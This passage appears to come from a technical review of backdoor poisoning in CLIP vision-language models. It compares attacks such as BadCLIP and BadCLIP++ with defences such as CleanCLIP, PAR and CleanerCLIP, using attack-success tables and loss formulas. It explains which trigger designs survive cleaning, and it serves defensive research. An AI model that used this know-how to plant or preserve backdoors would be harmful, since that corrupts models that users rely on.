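| Label-consistent | 19.33% / 83.58% | 18.43% / 70.12% | 13.43% / 0.9% | 18.99% / 11.08% |

The self-supervised loss alone almost eliminates the backdoor but reduces the model's accuracy by about a third. This loss doesn't match images to captions, so the two encoders become misaligned, which weakens the link between trigger and banana along with all the others. Adding the contrastive loss keeps the encoders aligned and clean accuracy within one percentage point of the poisoned model's, but part of the backdoor remains. At an ASR of 10.46%, the model still classifies about 5,200 of the 49,950 patched photographs as bananas. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 8 steadily lowered the ASR of the noise attack and left clean accuracy largely unchanged, so a weight of 1 may not be the best choice.

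After each treatment, Bansal and colleagues remeasured the distance between photographs and their copies with the noise trigger, and this distance also shows the change.

| Model | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| After contrastive fine-tuning | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.645 |
| After CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.715 |
| Never poisoned | 0.40 | 0.80 |

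CleanCLIP moves the vectors most of the way back to where a clean model would put them. However, the remaining distance is a poor substitute for the ASR, because a shift in the vector helps the attacker only if it points towards the banana caption. Supervised fine-tuning left a larger distance than CleanCLIP, but its ASR on this trigger was 0%, compared with 9.8% for CleanCLIP.

Cleaning the encoder also helps users who put their own linear classifier on top of it. Doing so before adding the classifier cut the attack success rate from 89.81% to 3.73%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 40%.

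#### How much depends on the clean data

With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, CleanCLIP still reduced the success rates of the noise and warp attacks to 5.9% and 0.16%. The patch attack succeeded 53.0% of the time with 10,000 pairs and 50.32% with 50,000. Bansal and colleagues conclude that backdoors triggered by visible patches are harder to remove than those triggered by invisible changes to the whole image. If training still made ten passes through the data, a smaller dataset also meant fewer updates, so shorter training may explain part of the difference between dataset sizes.

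The source of the pairs also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. Fine-tuning on 100,000 pairs from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with captions written for research, left the ASR at 29.31% for the patch and 0% for the faint noise. With pairs from SBU Captions, which come from a photo-sharing site, the ASR was 2.5% for the patch and 19.74% for the noise. Both collections lowered clean accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. A defender who can't measure the ASR can't tell which collection works better against the trigger in their model.

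These models were weak to begin with, so the researchers also planted the patch backdoor in the public CLIP model, which was trained on 400 million pairs. They did this by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of which were poisoned. CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs cut the ASR from 94.6% to 17% and lowered clean accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, kept CleanCLIP's training recipe but tried to choose better pairs for it. They have the suspect CLIP model list the objects in a picture, then give the list to a segmentation model, which tries to outline each object. If CLIP lists an umbrella that the segmentation model can't find, the umbrella is probably the target of a backdoor. The defender then includes more clean pairs about the labels that appear in the affected pictures. The attack success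 rate was 13.87% on the 400-million-pair model, against 17% for CleanCLIP, and 9.7% on the smaller one, against 10.6%.

Those gains are small, and the comparison is inexact. The CleanCLIP figures match those from the original experiments, where the target was a banana, not an umbrella. The detection test also used pictures into which Hossain and colleagues had pasted the real trigger. A defender with only clean pictures would have no such examples to give the detector.

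### When pretraining already used the self-supervised loss

Using the self-supervised loss from the start of training did not stop three of four backdoor attacks. When Bansal and colleagues trained models from scratch on poisoned data with CleanCLIP's combined loss, the label-consistent attack failed, with an ASR of 0.01%, but the patch, noise and warp attacks still reached 90.72%, 99.16% and 88.42%.

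A backdoor that forms under this loss is also harder to remove. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of models on the same poisoned data, one with the contrastive loss alone and the other with both losses. They ran CleanCLIP on each for 20 passes over 100,000 clean pairs, trying up to 14 learning rates. They counted a model as clean if its ASR was 5% or less, and reported the most accurate clean model.

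| Pretraining loss | Pretraining pairs | Clean accuracy before | Best clean accuracy with ASR of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3 million | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| Contrastive and self-supervised | 3 million | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| Contrastive | 6 million | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| Contrastive and self-supervised | 6 million | 23.86% | 13.05% |

The model pretrained with the contrastive loss alone kept its accuracy after cleaning, while the one pretrained with both losses and 6 million pairs lost 45% of its accuracy. Verma and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the public CLIP model. Cleaning reduced accuracy by 17% after contrastive poisoning and by 33% after poisoning with both losses. With a vision transformer as the image encoder, the reductions were 30% and 41%. So CleanCLIP doesn't always preserve accuracy, even with the contrastive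 loss alone. The paired models also differed in batch size, 256 against 128, which might explain some of the gap between them.

The researchers tested whether the second model's backdoor is hard to remove because the model has already trained on the cleaning loss, so that more training on it changes little. They added a third loss that was new to the model, assigning every clean picture to one of 1,000 groups and training the image encoder to predict the group. The backdoor remained hard to remove, even when a much stronger model assigned the groups. Adding a new loss is therefore not enough, and the cause is still unclear.

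The figures in the table are best cases, because picking the best model requires knowing the trigger. This matters little for models pretrained with only the contrastive loss. Their accuracy stayed high and their ASR fell smoothly during cleaning, so a defender could train for as long as their compute budget allowed and keep the final model. For models pretrained with both losses, the best model came partway through cleaning. Further training could lower accuracy and raise the ASR again, and a defender without the trigger would not know when to stop. This matters in practice because successors to CLIP, such as SLIP, use self-supervised losses to improve accuracy.

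Verma and colleagues also put five poisoned pairs among the 100,000 cleaning pairs, a share of 0.005%. For a model pretrained with the contrastive loss on 6 million pairs, CleanCLIP could then lower the ASR only to about 30% to 50% without reducing accuracy. The corresponding model pretrained with both losses lost about 80% of its accuracy by the time its ASR reached 5%. On the smaller dataset, no version of the model pretrained with both losses had an ASR below 90%. Five poisoned pairs are easy to miss, so CleanCLIP can fail on data that looks clean.

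### Triggers that survive the augmentation

Bansal and colleagues' patch and overlay both consist of random noise. Singh and colleagues replaced the noise with simple regular patterns and left the rest of the attack unchanged. One pattern is a 16-by-16-pixel patch of one-pixel stripes in saturated colours. The others cover the whole picture with very faint stripes, low-contrast triangles, or the word "Watermarked" in half-transparent red. To plant the backdoor for each pattern, they fine-tuned the public CLIP model for five passes over 400,000 image-caption pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned.

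CleanCLIP, using 250,000 clean pairs, did much worse against regular patterns than against a random patch. On a model with a ResNet-50 image encoder (a convolutional network), the attack success rate after CleanCLIP was 14.5% for the random patch and 62.3% for the striped one. Poor tuning for the striped patch can't explain the difference, because the researchers had used that patch to choose CleanCLIP's learning rate and batch size.

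They suggest that the random triggers fail because AutoAugment already includes something like random noise, whereas stripes resemble none of its distortions. The standard AutoAugment operations don't add noise, so any overlap must be indirect. Experiments do support the broader idea that augmentation removes triggers it imitates. When the researchers added stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions, the ASR fell from 61.8% to 0.1% for the faint-stripe overlay, but only from 42.4% to 34.6% for the text overlay. This limits the defense, because a defender can't imitate every pattern an attacker might choose.

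For the striped patch, the self-supervised loss seems to contribute nothing at all. Raising its weight as far as 1,000 damaged clean accuracy and left the ASR roughly constant. The learning rate had a much larger effect:

| Learning rate | Passes | Clean accuracy | ASR, striped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 5 | 55.5% | 89.1% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 5 | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 10 | 49.7% | 33.0% |
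| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 5 | 49.8% | 16.8% |

In Bansal and colleagues' ablation, fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone left the random patch's attack success rate at 99.8%, while adding CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss, with the same data and learning rate, brought it down to 10.46%. Singh and colleagues infer that CleanCLIP works by moving the weights away from the poisoned model and that the self-supervised loss is irrelevant, but this result shows that their claim is too general. More likely, the self-supervised loss helps against triggers that its distortions disturb, and only distance from the poisoned weights helps against the rest.

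### Perturb and Recover

PAR (Perturb and Recover), which Singh and colleagues published in the Findings of the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, makes that distance part of the loss. The defender keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model. For each batch of $B$ clean pairs, PAR measures how far the picture vectors have moved from those of the frozen copy:

$$
S_\phi = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\left\|\phi(x_n)-\phi_P(x_n)\right\|_2^2 = 2-\frac{2}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\cos\big(\phi(x_n),\phi_P(x_n)\big)
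$$

Here $\phi$ is the image encoder in training and $\phi_P$ the poisoned one. $S_\psi$ is the same quantity for the captions and the text encoder $\psi$. The loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_\phi\le\kappa]\,S_\phi+\mathbb{1}[S_\psi\le\kappa]\,S_\psi\Big)
$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa$ is a threshold. Because of the minus sign, training increases both distances. Once a distance passes $\kappa$, its term drops out and the contrastive loss takes over, which restores the match between pictures and captions. If the vectors drift back below the threshold, the term switches on again.

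Singh and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 2.15. At that distance, the average cosine between a clean picture's old and new vectors is $1-2.15/2=-0.075$, so the two vectors are typically slightly more than 90° apart. The model can still work because CLIP uses only the cosines between pictures and captions. Rotating all the picture and caption vectors together, for example, would move them without changing those cosines.

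Because of the same property, a large distance from the poisoned model doesn't guarantee that the trigger has gone. Reversing the sign of every vector in both encoders, for example, would raise $S_\phi$ and $S_\psi$ to their maximum of 4 without affecting the backdoor. PAR relies on training to break the trigger's effect and then rebuild only what the clean pairs require.

The training curves fit this description. In a model with the text overlay, the contrastive loss rose quickly while the vectors moved away, then fell after the vectors reached the threshold. The ASR fell during both phases.

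#### Schedule and settings

PAR makes ten passes over 250,000 clean pairs. The learning rate starts high, at $3\times10^{-5}$, to move the weights away from their starting point. It falls linearly to $3\times10^{-6}$ over the first five passes, then follows a cosine curve down to $10^{-9}$. PAR alters the images only mildly, adding Gaussian noise and blanking out a square that covers 0.5% to 1% of the area, each with a probability of one half. A training step takes the same amount of compute as in CleanCLIP, because the forward pass through the frozen copy replaces the one for altered data, but the researchers ran PAR for twice as many passes.

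PAR's schedule accounts for a good part of its result. On the ResNet-50 model, the striped-patch attack still succeeded 42.4% of the time after PAR with its own schedule, and 51.5% with CleanCLIP's. For the faint stripes, the success rates were 0.1% and 25.4%. Even with CleanCLIP's schedule, PAR did better than CleanCLIP, which left success rates of 62.3% for the striped patch and 61.8% for the faint stripes.

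They chose the threshold on the ResNet-50 model with the striped patch so that clean accuracy matched CleanCLIP's. They kept the same threshold for all other triggers and for a second backbone, ViT-B/32, a transformer that reads a picture as 32-by-32-pixel tiles. The table gives the ASR on ImageNet.

| Trigger | ResNet-50: poisoned | CleanCLIP | PAR | ViT-B/32: poisoned | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
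| Random patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% | 89.9% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Random-noise overlay | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Faint-stripe overlay | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% | 99.7% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Text overlay | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% | 99.8% | 62.9% | 37.3% |
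| Warp | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – | – |

PAR matched or beat CleanCLIP in every row. Both methods reduced clean accuracy from 57–60% to 53–56%. PAR was less effective against BadCLIP, an attack that tailors its patch to the model, and left attack success rates of 30.4% on ResNet-50 and 18.2% on ViT-B/32.

PAR also tolerated impure data better than CleanCLIP. With 50 poisoned pictures among the 250,000 clean pairs, it reduced the faint-stripe attack's success rate from 95.6% to 10.7%, though clean accuracy fell to 50.8%. This was four times the contamination that severely weakened CleanCLIP in Verma and colleagues' tests, but the triggers and models were different. Singh and colleagues did not test PAR on a model pretrained with a self-supervised loss, the case in which CleanCLIP was least effective.

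### What survives PAR

The clearest failure is the striped patch on ViT-B/32, where about half the attack remained. A higher threshold helped only a little: at 2.3, the ASR was still 40.6%, and clean accuracy had fallen from 54.4% to 52.3%. On ResNet-50, a higher threshold could remove the same trigger completely with a modest loss of accuracy. On ViT-L/14, a much larger transformer, PAR reduced the ASR to 0.0% at the standard setting, but clean accuracy dropped from 73.5% to 65.8%. The outcome depends on both the model and the trigger, and no single threshold is safe for every combination.

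Results also vary between runs. Over three runs on ResNet-50, the striped-patch ASR averaged 42.4%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points. The gap between PAR and CleanCLIP also depends on the target. With "strawberry" as the target, the ASR was 28.8% after PAR and 72.9% after CleanCLIP. With "refrigerator", it was 34.4% and 37.7%.

A backdoor can also look weaker in classification than it is in other uses. Singh and colleagues tested the cleaned models on retrieval, where the model picks the best captions for a COCO picture. They counted the attack as successful if a caption with the target appeared among the top five. For the triangle overlay on ViT-B/32, PAR's ASR was 15.9% in ImageNet classification but 91.5% in retrieval. Five captions give the attacker more chances than one label does, but the gap is still large. On that model, the top caption was correct for 43.4% of clean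 pictures but only 2.1% of pictures with triangles.

A trigger can still affect a model after its ASR falls to near zero. On ResNet-50, PAR reduced the faint-stripe overlay's ASR in classification to 0.1%, but the cleaned model ranked the correct caption first for only 27.9% of striped images, compared with 44.0% of clean ones. The stripes make up just 3% of each blended image, so they should make little difference to a model that ignores them.

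On a ResNet-50 CLIP model that had never been poisoned, PAR reduced ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 54.3% and COCO retrieval from 72.8% to 70.0%. A defender who only suspects a backdoor therefore has to decide whether the suspicion justifies losing about five points of ImageNet accuracy. When the researchers poisoned a cleaned model again and ran PAR a second time, the ASR fell from 98.0% to 0.1%, but accuracy ended at 48.2%, about ten points below that of the original poisoned model.

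### Cleaning with synthetic pairs

These methods need a large set of pairs that the defender can trust. For PAR on ResNet-50, cutting the set from 250,000 pairs to 50,000 raised the ASR of the striped patch from 42.4% to 76.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 53.0% to 48.4%. A defender cannot realistically check 250,000 web images for an unknown trigger.

Singh and colleagues therefore tried SynthCLIP, a public dataset that pairs captions with pictures generated by a text-to-image model. An attacker who posts poisoned pictures on the web can't place them directly in this dataset, but the defender has to trust the generator instead. They used PAR with the same settings on a ViT-B/32 CLIP model.

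| Trigger | Cleaning data | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR | COCO retrieval | COCO ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | 250,000 real pairs | 54.4% | 50.1% | 69.5% | 53.5% |
| Striped patch | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 50.0% | 15.9% | 71.0% | 22.6% |
| Striped patch | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 48.0% | 3.7% | 69.4% | 8.8% |
| Text overlay | 250,000 real pairs | 56.1% | 37.3% | 70.2% | 45.4% |
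| Text overlay | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 49.5% | 5.9% | 70.2% | 15.1% |
| Text overlay | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 49.3% | 5.2% | 70.2% | 11.0% |

Fine-tuning on synthetic pairs removed far more of the backdoor than fine-tuning on real ones. It also lowered ImageNet accuracy by another four to seven points, while retrieval held steady or improved slightly. Singh and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to generated pictures differing from the real ones used in pretraining, and the retrieval scores to SynthCLIP's better captions. The unfamiliar pictures may also help remove the backdoor, because a model that doesn't yet fit its fine-tuning data has to change more. Lower accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the better removal, since the striped patch still worked 40.6% of the time when a higher threshold lowered the real-data model's accuracy to 52.3%.

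## Training CLIP with counterfactual captions

CleanCLIP rewrites captions only in ways meant to keep their meaning. CleanerCLIP (2024) extends it with counterfactual captions, which are deliberately altered to be wrong, such as "white dog chasing ball" for a picture of a brown dog, and trains the model to score them below the right ones. The method was a response to BadCLIP, an attack that CleanCLIP barely weakens.

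### An attack that hides among real images

CleanCLIP works by breaking up the separate cluster that pictures with ordinary triggers form, but BadCLIP is designed to leave no such cluster. The attacker uses a clean CLIP model to optimise the patch in advance, so that patched pictures lie close to real pictures of the target and to captions that describe it. The poisoned pairs also use many different captions about the target instead of one fixed phrase. Training on these pairs therefore changes the model less, which probably makes the backdoor harder to remove.

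*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared BadCLIP with eleven other attacks on the public ResNet-50 CLIP model. CleanCLIP cut the attack success rate (ASR) of an ordinary random patch from 97.00% to 17.13%, but BadCLIP's only from 98.81% to 89.60%. In a retrieval test after CleanCLIP fine-tuning on COCO, BadCLIP still placed the target in the top ten results 95.94% of the time, while none of the other eleven attacks did so more than 4.02% of the time.

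BadCLIP also survives when a user trains a linear classifier on top of the frozen image encoder. Its ASR on ImageNet was then 76.00%, compared with less than 1.4% for each of the other attacks. The patch backdoor in Bansal and colleagues' model also survived this step, but they had trained that model from scratch on poisoned data, whereas Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on poisoned data.

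However, BadCLIP's triggered pictures don't blend in completely with real bananas. When Liang and colleagues projected the vectors onto the main directions of variation among clean pictures, the centres of the two groups were clearly separated. A defence may therefore have a larger difference to exploit than the attack's design suggests.

### Writing a counterfactual caption

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *TA-Cleaner*, blame CleanCLIP's failure on its captions. (TA-Cleaner was their first name for the method now called CleanerCLIP.) CleanCLIP often replaces a word with a synonym, and synonyms lie close together in CLIP's vector space, so the caption's vector hardly changes. They plotted a public CLIP model's vectors for synonyms and for random words, and estimated densities of 0.0476 and 0.0381 respectively. The difference is modest, and the densities seem to come from a two-dimensional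 projection that distorts distances, so they support the diagnosis only weakly.

Their remedy is to add captions whose meaning really does change. In each pass through the clean data, the defender picks $K$ pairs at random and does the following:

1. A parser finds the verbs in the caption that relate one thing to another. The method selects one verb, with its subject, its object and any adjectives.
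2. These become a short factual caption of the form "(adjective) subject verb (adjective) object". The method keeps or drops the adjectives at random. If the caption is only a phrase, such as "a picture of an apple", it keeps just "apple".
3. The method makes a counterfactual version of the short caption by replacing the adjectives, the verb or the nouns, chosen at random. If the caption has no adjective or no verb to replace, it makes a different kind of replacement.
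4. The encoders turn the picture and its captions into vectors, and the defender adds a loss on these vectors to CleanCLIP's.

The method alters all three kinds of word because the defender doesn't know whether the attacker's target is an object, a quality, a relation or a whole sentence. Xun and colleagues took the new words from WordNet, a lexical database, and from three lists of 3,000 words, one for each kind of replacement, that they generated with ChatGPT. The lists include common and rare words to spread the counterfactual captions widely over the vector space.

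The caption "A small brown dog is chasing a red ball on the beach" might be shortened to "brown dog chasing red ball". Its counterfactual versions could be "white dog chasing blue ball" (adjectives changed), "brown dog burying red ball" (verb changed) and "brown horse chasing red kite" (nouns changed). Xun and colleagues don't describe any check that the altered captions are false. If the new adjective is "furry", the caption may still fit the picture, and the model then learns to reject a correct description.

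CleanerCLIP fine-tunes a pretrained model on clean pairs, picking its samples at random without trying to detect poison. Some later accounts describe the method incorrectly, including *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026), which presents it as a pretraining defence that looks for abnormally strong correlations and writes counterfactuals for samples that may be poisoned.

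### The added loss

Write $I_i$ for the vector of picture $i$, $p_i$ for that of its short factual caption and $n_i$ for that of its counterfactual caption. The loss has one part that compares a picture with captions and one that compares a caption with pictures:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{i2t}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_i,p_i\rangle/t_p}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\langle I_i,p_j\rangle/t_p}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\langle I_i,n_k\rangle/t_n}}
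$$

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{t2i}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\langle p_i,I_i\rangle/t_p}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\langle p_i,I_j\rangle/t_p}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\langle n_i,I_k\rangle/t_n}}
$$

The temperatures $t_p$ and $t_n$ control how sharply the loss responds to the factual and the counterfactual captions. The total loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{i2t}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{t2i}}\big)
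$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}}$ is the combined loss from the previous section and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

These formulas reconstruct what Xun and colleagues evidently intended, because the indices in the printed versions are mixed up. In the printed $\mathcal{L}_{\text{i2t}}$, for example, the last sum runs over $k$ but its terms contain only $i$. The printed algorithm also uses the same symbol for the factual and counterfactual captions. The reconstruction of the second formula is less certain than that of the first, and follows the pattern of CLIP's caption-to-image loss.

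To see what the loss does, suppose $K$ is 2 and the other picture shows a woman with an umbrella. The similarities below are invented, and both temperatures are 0.3, the value Xun and colleagues chose.

| Caption compared with the dog picture | Similarity $s$ | $e^{s/0.3}$ | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown dog chasing red ball" (its factual caption) | 0.30 | 2.72 | 34% |
| "brown horse chasing red kite" (its counterfactual) | 0.27 | 2.46 | 31% |
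| "woman holding green umbrella" | 0.10 | 1.40 | 18% |
| "woman holding green guitar" | 0.09 | 1.35 | 17% |

The loss for this picture is $-\ln 0.343 = 1.07$. If training lowers the similarity of the horse caption to 0.10, the factual caption's share rises to 40% and the loss falls to 0.93. Training pushes each wrong caption away from the picture in proportion to its share, so it pushes the horse caption about 1.8 times as hard as the umbrella caption.

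This advantage matters much less when $K$ is large. With 1,000 samples compared at once, the denominator contains 2,000 captions. The picture's own counterfactual still gets only 1.8 times the push of an unrelated caption, so nearly all of the push comes from the unrelated ones. If the last sum is instead computed as printed, it counts the picture's own counterfactual $K$ times, which makes it far more influential. Anyone reimplementing the method must therefore choose between the two versions.

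The defender also has to decide how to batch the samples, which the printed algorithm doesn't specify. With 500,000 pairs in batches of 64, 1,000 randomly chosen samples would average about one for every eight batches, too few to compare with each other unless the defender groups them separately.

### Results against six attacks

Xun and colleagues started from the public ResNet-50 CLIP model. For each attack, they poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs and fine-tuned the model on the full set for five passes. They then ran each defence for ten passes over what appears to be the same 500,000 pairs without the poison. If so, the defender's data included the original, unpatched versions of the poisoned pictures, which a real defender would have only by luck.

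Each cell in their table gives the top-1 ASR, then the top-10 ASR. Top-1 ASR is the share of triggered pictures for which the target is the model's first choice among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and top-10 ASR is the share for which the target is among its first ten choices.

| Attack | Undefended | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | 91.28% / 99.19% | 1.88% / 17.11% | 0.45% / 6.77% |
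| Faint overlay (Blended) | 68.7% / 90.14% | 13.29% / 47.97% | 12.84% / 46.72% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 80.08% / 96.11% | 10.06% / 44.89% | 1.41% / 15.70% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 91.83% / 99.12% | 0.53% / 4.58% | 0.15% / 2.19% |
| Hidden per-image pattern (SSBA) | 50.08% / 92.16% | 3.87% / 33.29% | 1.06% / 10.27% |
| BadCLIP | 99.27% / 99.83% | 69.87% / 91.96% | 17.85% / 28.08% |

The largest gain is against BadCLIP. CleanCLIP lowered its attack success rate from 99.27% to 69.87%, and CleanerCLIP lowered it to 17.85%. At that rate, the attack still succeeds on about 8,900 of the 49,950 ImageNet validation photographs outside the target class. Clean accuracy fell from 58.77% to 51.29% with CleanerCLIP, but it fell to 52.61% with CleanCLIP alone, so the counterfactual captions added little to the loss. PAR left BadCLIP with a success rate of 30.4% on the same type of encoder, though in a separately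 poisoned model.

CleanerCLIP barely improved on CleanCLIP against the faint overlay, with an attack success rate of 12.84% compared with 13.29%. The target still appeared among the top ten classes for nearly half of the triggered pictures, whereas an unrelated class chosen at random would appear there 1% of the time. The trigger therefore still moves the target up the ranking for many pictures, even when the target doesn't come first. This matters in search, where users see several results.

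Xun and colleagues also used more samples per pass against BadCLIP (3,000) than against the other five attacks (1,000), because they found that a smaller number was not enough. A defender who doesn't know the attack would have to use 3,000 every time. The table doesn't show how this would affect clean accuracy in the other five cases.

Xun and colleagues also cleaned a model poisoned with the patch, then trained linear classifiers on its image encoder for nine other datasets. On all nine, accuracy was close to that after CleanCLIP. Accuracy on pet breeds was 77.21%, down from 80.27% for the original public model, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.32%, down from 85.01%.

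### Why would changing captions weaken an image trigger?

Xun and colleagues argue that BadCLIP moves the vectors of triggered pictures towards the target caption's vector but leaves the caption vectors where they were. If fine-tuning on rewritten captions then moves the caption vectors, the trigger sends pictures to the target caption's old position. This would explain why rewriting captions can affect a trigger that is in the picture.

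This explanation is incomplete. The target caption has to stay close to real pictures of the target, or the model will stop recognising them. If the triggered pictures were thoroughly mixed in with the real ones, moving the caption could not separate the two groups. Either they aren't thoroughly mixed, as the offset that Liang and colleagues observed suggests, or the image encoder changes as well.

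The added loss does train the image encoder. To score "brown dog chasing red ball" above "white dog chasing blue ball", the encoder has to record the colours of the dog and the ball as well as the presence of a dog. If the picture's vector has to include more of this detail, a patch may lose some influence. But the clean pictures don't contain the patch, so any such loss is a side effect, as it is in CleanCLIP.

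#### What the ablations establish

Xun and colleagues varied three settings. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, a larger $\beta$ gave a better defence. This is fair evidence that the added loss helps, because the AdamW optimiser rescales its updates, so giving a term more weight mainly changes their direction rather than their size.

They tried five pairs of temperatures against the patch attack. A lower temperature gives the corresponding captions more weight in the loss. The defence was weaker when $t_p$ was higher than $t_n$, and also when both were relatively high. They attribute the first result to the counterfactual captions having too little influence on the model. But a high $t_p$ with a low $t_n$ gives those captions more relative influence, so the result doesn't straightforwardly support the explanation. They finally chose 0.3 for both, which gave a strong defence with little effect on clean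 accuracy.

Against the patch, 50 samples per pass were enough to cut the ASR sharply after one pass, while against BadCLIP, it took 2,000 to 3,000. Even 3,000 is only 0.6% of the 500,000 pairs, so the added loss seems to have a large effect for so little data.

None of these tests shows that the captions have to be counterfactual. Replacing the altered captions with captions from unrelated pictures would test that directly, and the arithmetic above suggests that unrelated captions may already produce most of the improvement. Freezing one encoder at a time would show whether the improvement comes from the captions or from the pictures. It would also be useful to measure the distance between photographs and their triggered copies, as Bansal and colleagues did to show that CleanCLIP changes the image encoder.

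#### The learning rate

A more serious problem with the comparison to CleanCLIP is that Xun and colleagues ran CleanCLIP at a learning rate of $4.5\times10^{-6}$ and CleanerCLIP at $5\times10^{-5}$, about eleven times higher. The learning rate alone can make a large difference, as it did when Singh and colleagues ran CleanCLIP on the striped patch. Some of the 52-point improvement on BadCLIP might therefore come from larger updates rather than from the captions. Running CleanCLIP at the higher rate would have shown how much.

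### Later tests of the method

Liang and colleagues avoid this particular problem by running plain fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP at the same learning rate of $4.5\times10^{-6}$. Each method made ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs, and CleanerCLIP used only 200 counterfactual samples per pass, with a weight of 2. The table gives the ASR on ImageNet.

| Attack | Undefended | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
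|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 97.00% | 64.52% | 17.13% | 38.77% |
| Faint overlay | 99.62% | 57.85% | 18.43% | 14.05% |
| Wave pattern | 89.48% | 80.38% | 30.89% | 15.02% |
| Warp | 98.37% | 32.45% | 14.24% | 2.05% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% | 1.61% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.32% |

The BadCLIP result is better than the original one, at 1.61%, with a clean accuracy of 52.95%, so the learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. This doesn't prove that the captions do, because Liang and colleagues also turned on a "mosaic-based" augmentation for CleanerCLIP, which usually means combining several pictures into one. Xun and colleagues don't mention such an augmentation.

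CleanerCLIP had almost eliminated the ordinary patch attack in the original experiments, but here it surprisingly left an ASR of 38.77%, more than twice that of CleanCLIP. It also did worse than CleanCLIP against BadEncoder and INACTIVE, but better against the other ten of the thirteen attacks tested. The small number of samples doesn't obviously explain the patch result, since Xun and colleagues found 50 per pass enough for that attack. Oddly, 200 samples were enough to almost eliminate BadCLIP, which was supposed to need thousands. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't assume that CleanerCLIP will work better than CleanCLIP.

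BadCLIP++, the successor that Liang and colleagues introduce, defeats CleanerCLIP almost completely. Its triggered pictures form a tighter group and lie closer to real pictures of the target. This fits the idea that CleanerCLIP needs some gap between the two groups, but BadCLIP++ also lets the attacker control the training so that later fine-tuning disturbs the backdoor less. Adding one such measure raised the ASR after CleanCLIP from 81.13% to 99.98%. CleanerCLIP may therefore fail against BadCLIP++ because of where the pictures lie, because the weights resist change, or both.

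These results are not an independent replication, because Siyuan Liang is an author of both papers and of the original BadCLIP attack. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), from a different group, gives only weak support. It uses CleanerCLIP as a baseline for its own defence, which finds and repaints suspicious parts of an image, and reports an ASR of 19.87% for BadCLIP after CleanerCLIP, close to the original 17.85%.

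However, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give the same 19.87% for two different datasets. For the faint overlay, they report a clean accuracy of 52.61% and an attack success rate of 12.84%, which match Xun and colleagues' figures to the second decimal place. Yet Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's experiments are supposed to use a different encoder, ViT-B/16, and a test set with 10 classes instead of 1,000. Separate experiments are unlikely to agree so closely, so at least some of the baseline figures probably come from earlier papers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also wrongly describe CleanerCLIP as purifying features with the model's internal activations.

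A defence can also counter strong attacks on CLIP from the image side. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang (2025) trains only 0.27% of CLIP's parameters, using a few clean examples from the user's own task. On ImageNet, the method reduced the ASR of the most advanced multimodal attacks from 89.70% to 2.76%. It needs no counterfactual captions, which suggests that not every defence has to fix the weakness Xun and colleagues identified in CleanCLIP's captions.

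### Triggers in captions

Xun and colleagues tested the method only on image triggers and state that its performance against text triggers is unknown. Although the method trains the text encoder on altered captions, a rare trigger word such as "cf" would almost never appear in the clean captions or the replacement lists, so fine-tuning would barely change its token embedding. Random replacements would also rarely produce the sentence structure or writing style that some text triggers rely on. Counterfactual text is more direct when the defender knows the trigger and can include it in the training pairs, as in some unlearning methods for language models.

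## Searching for the trigger or for weak directions in CLIP

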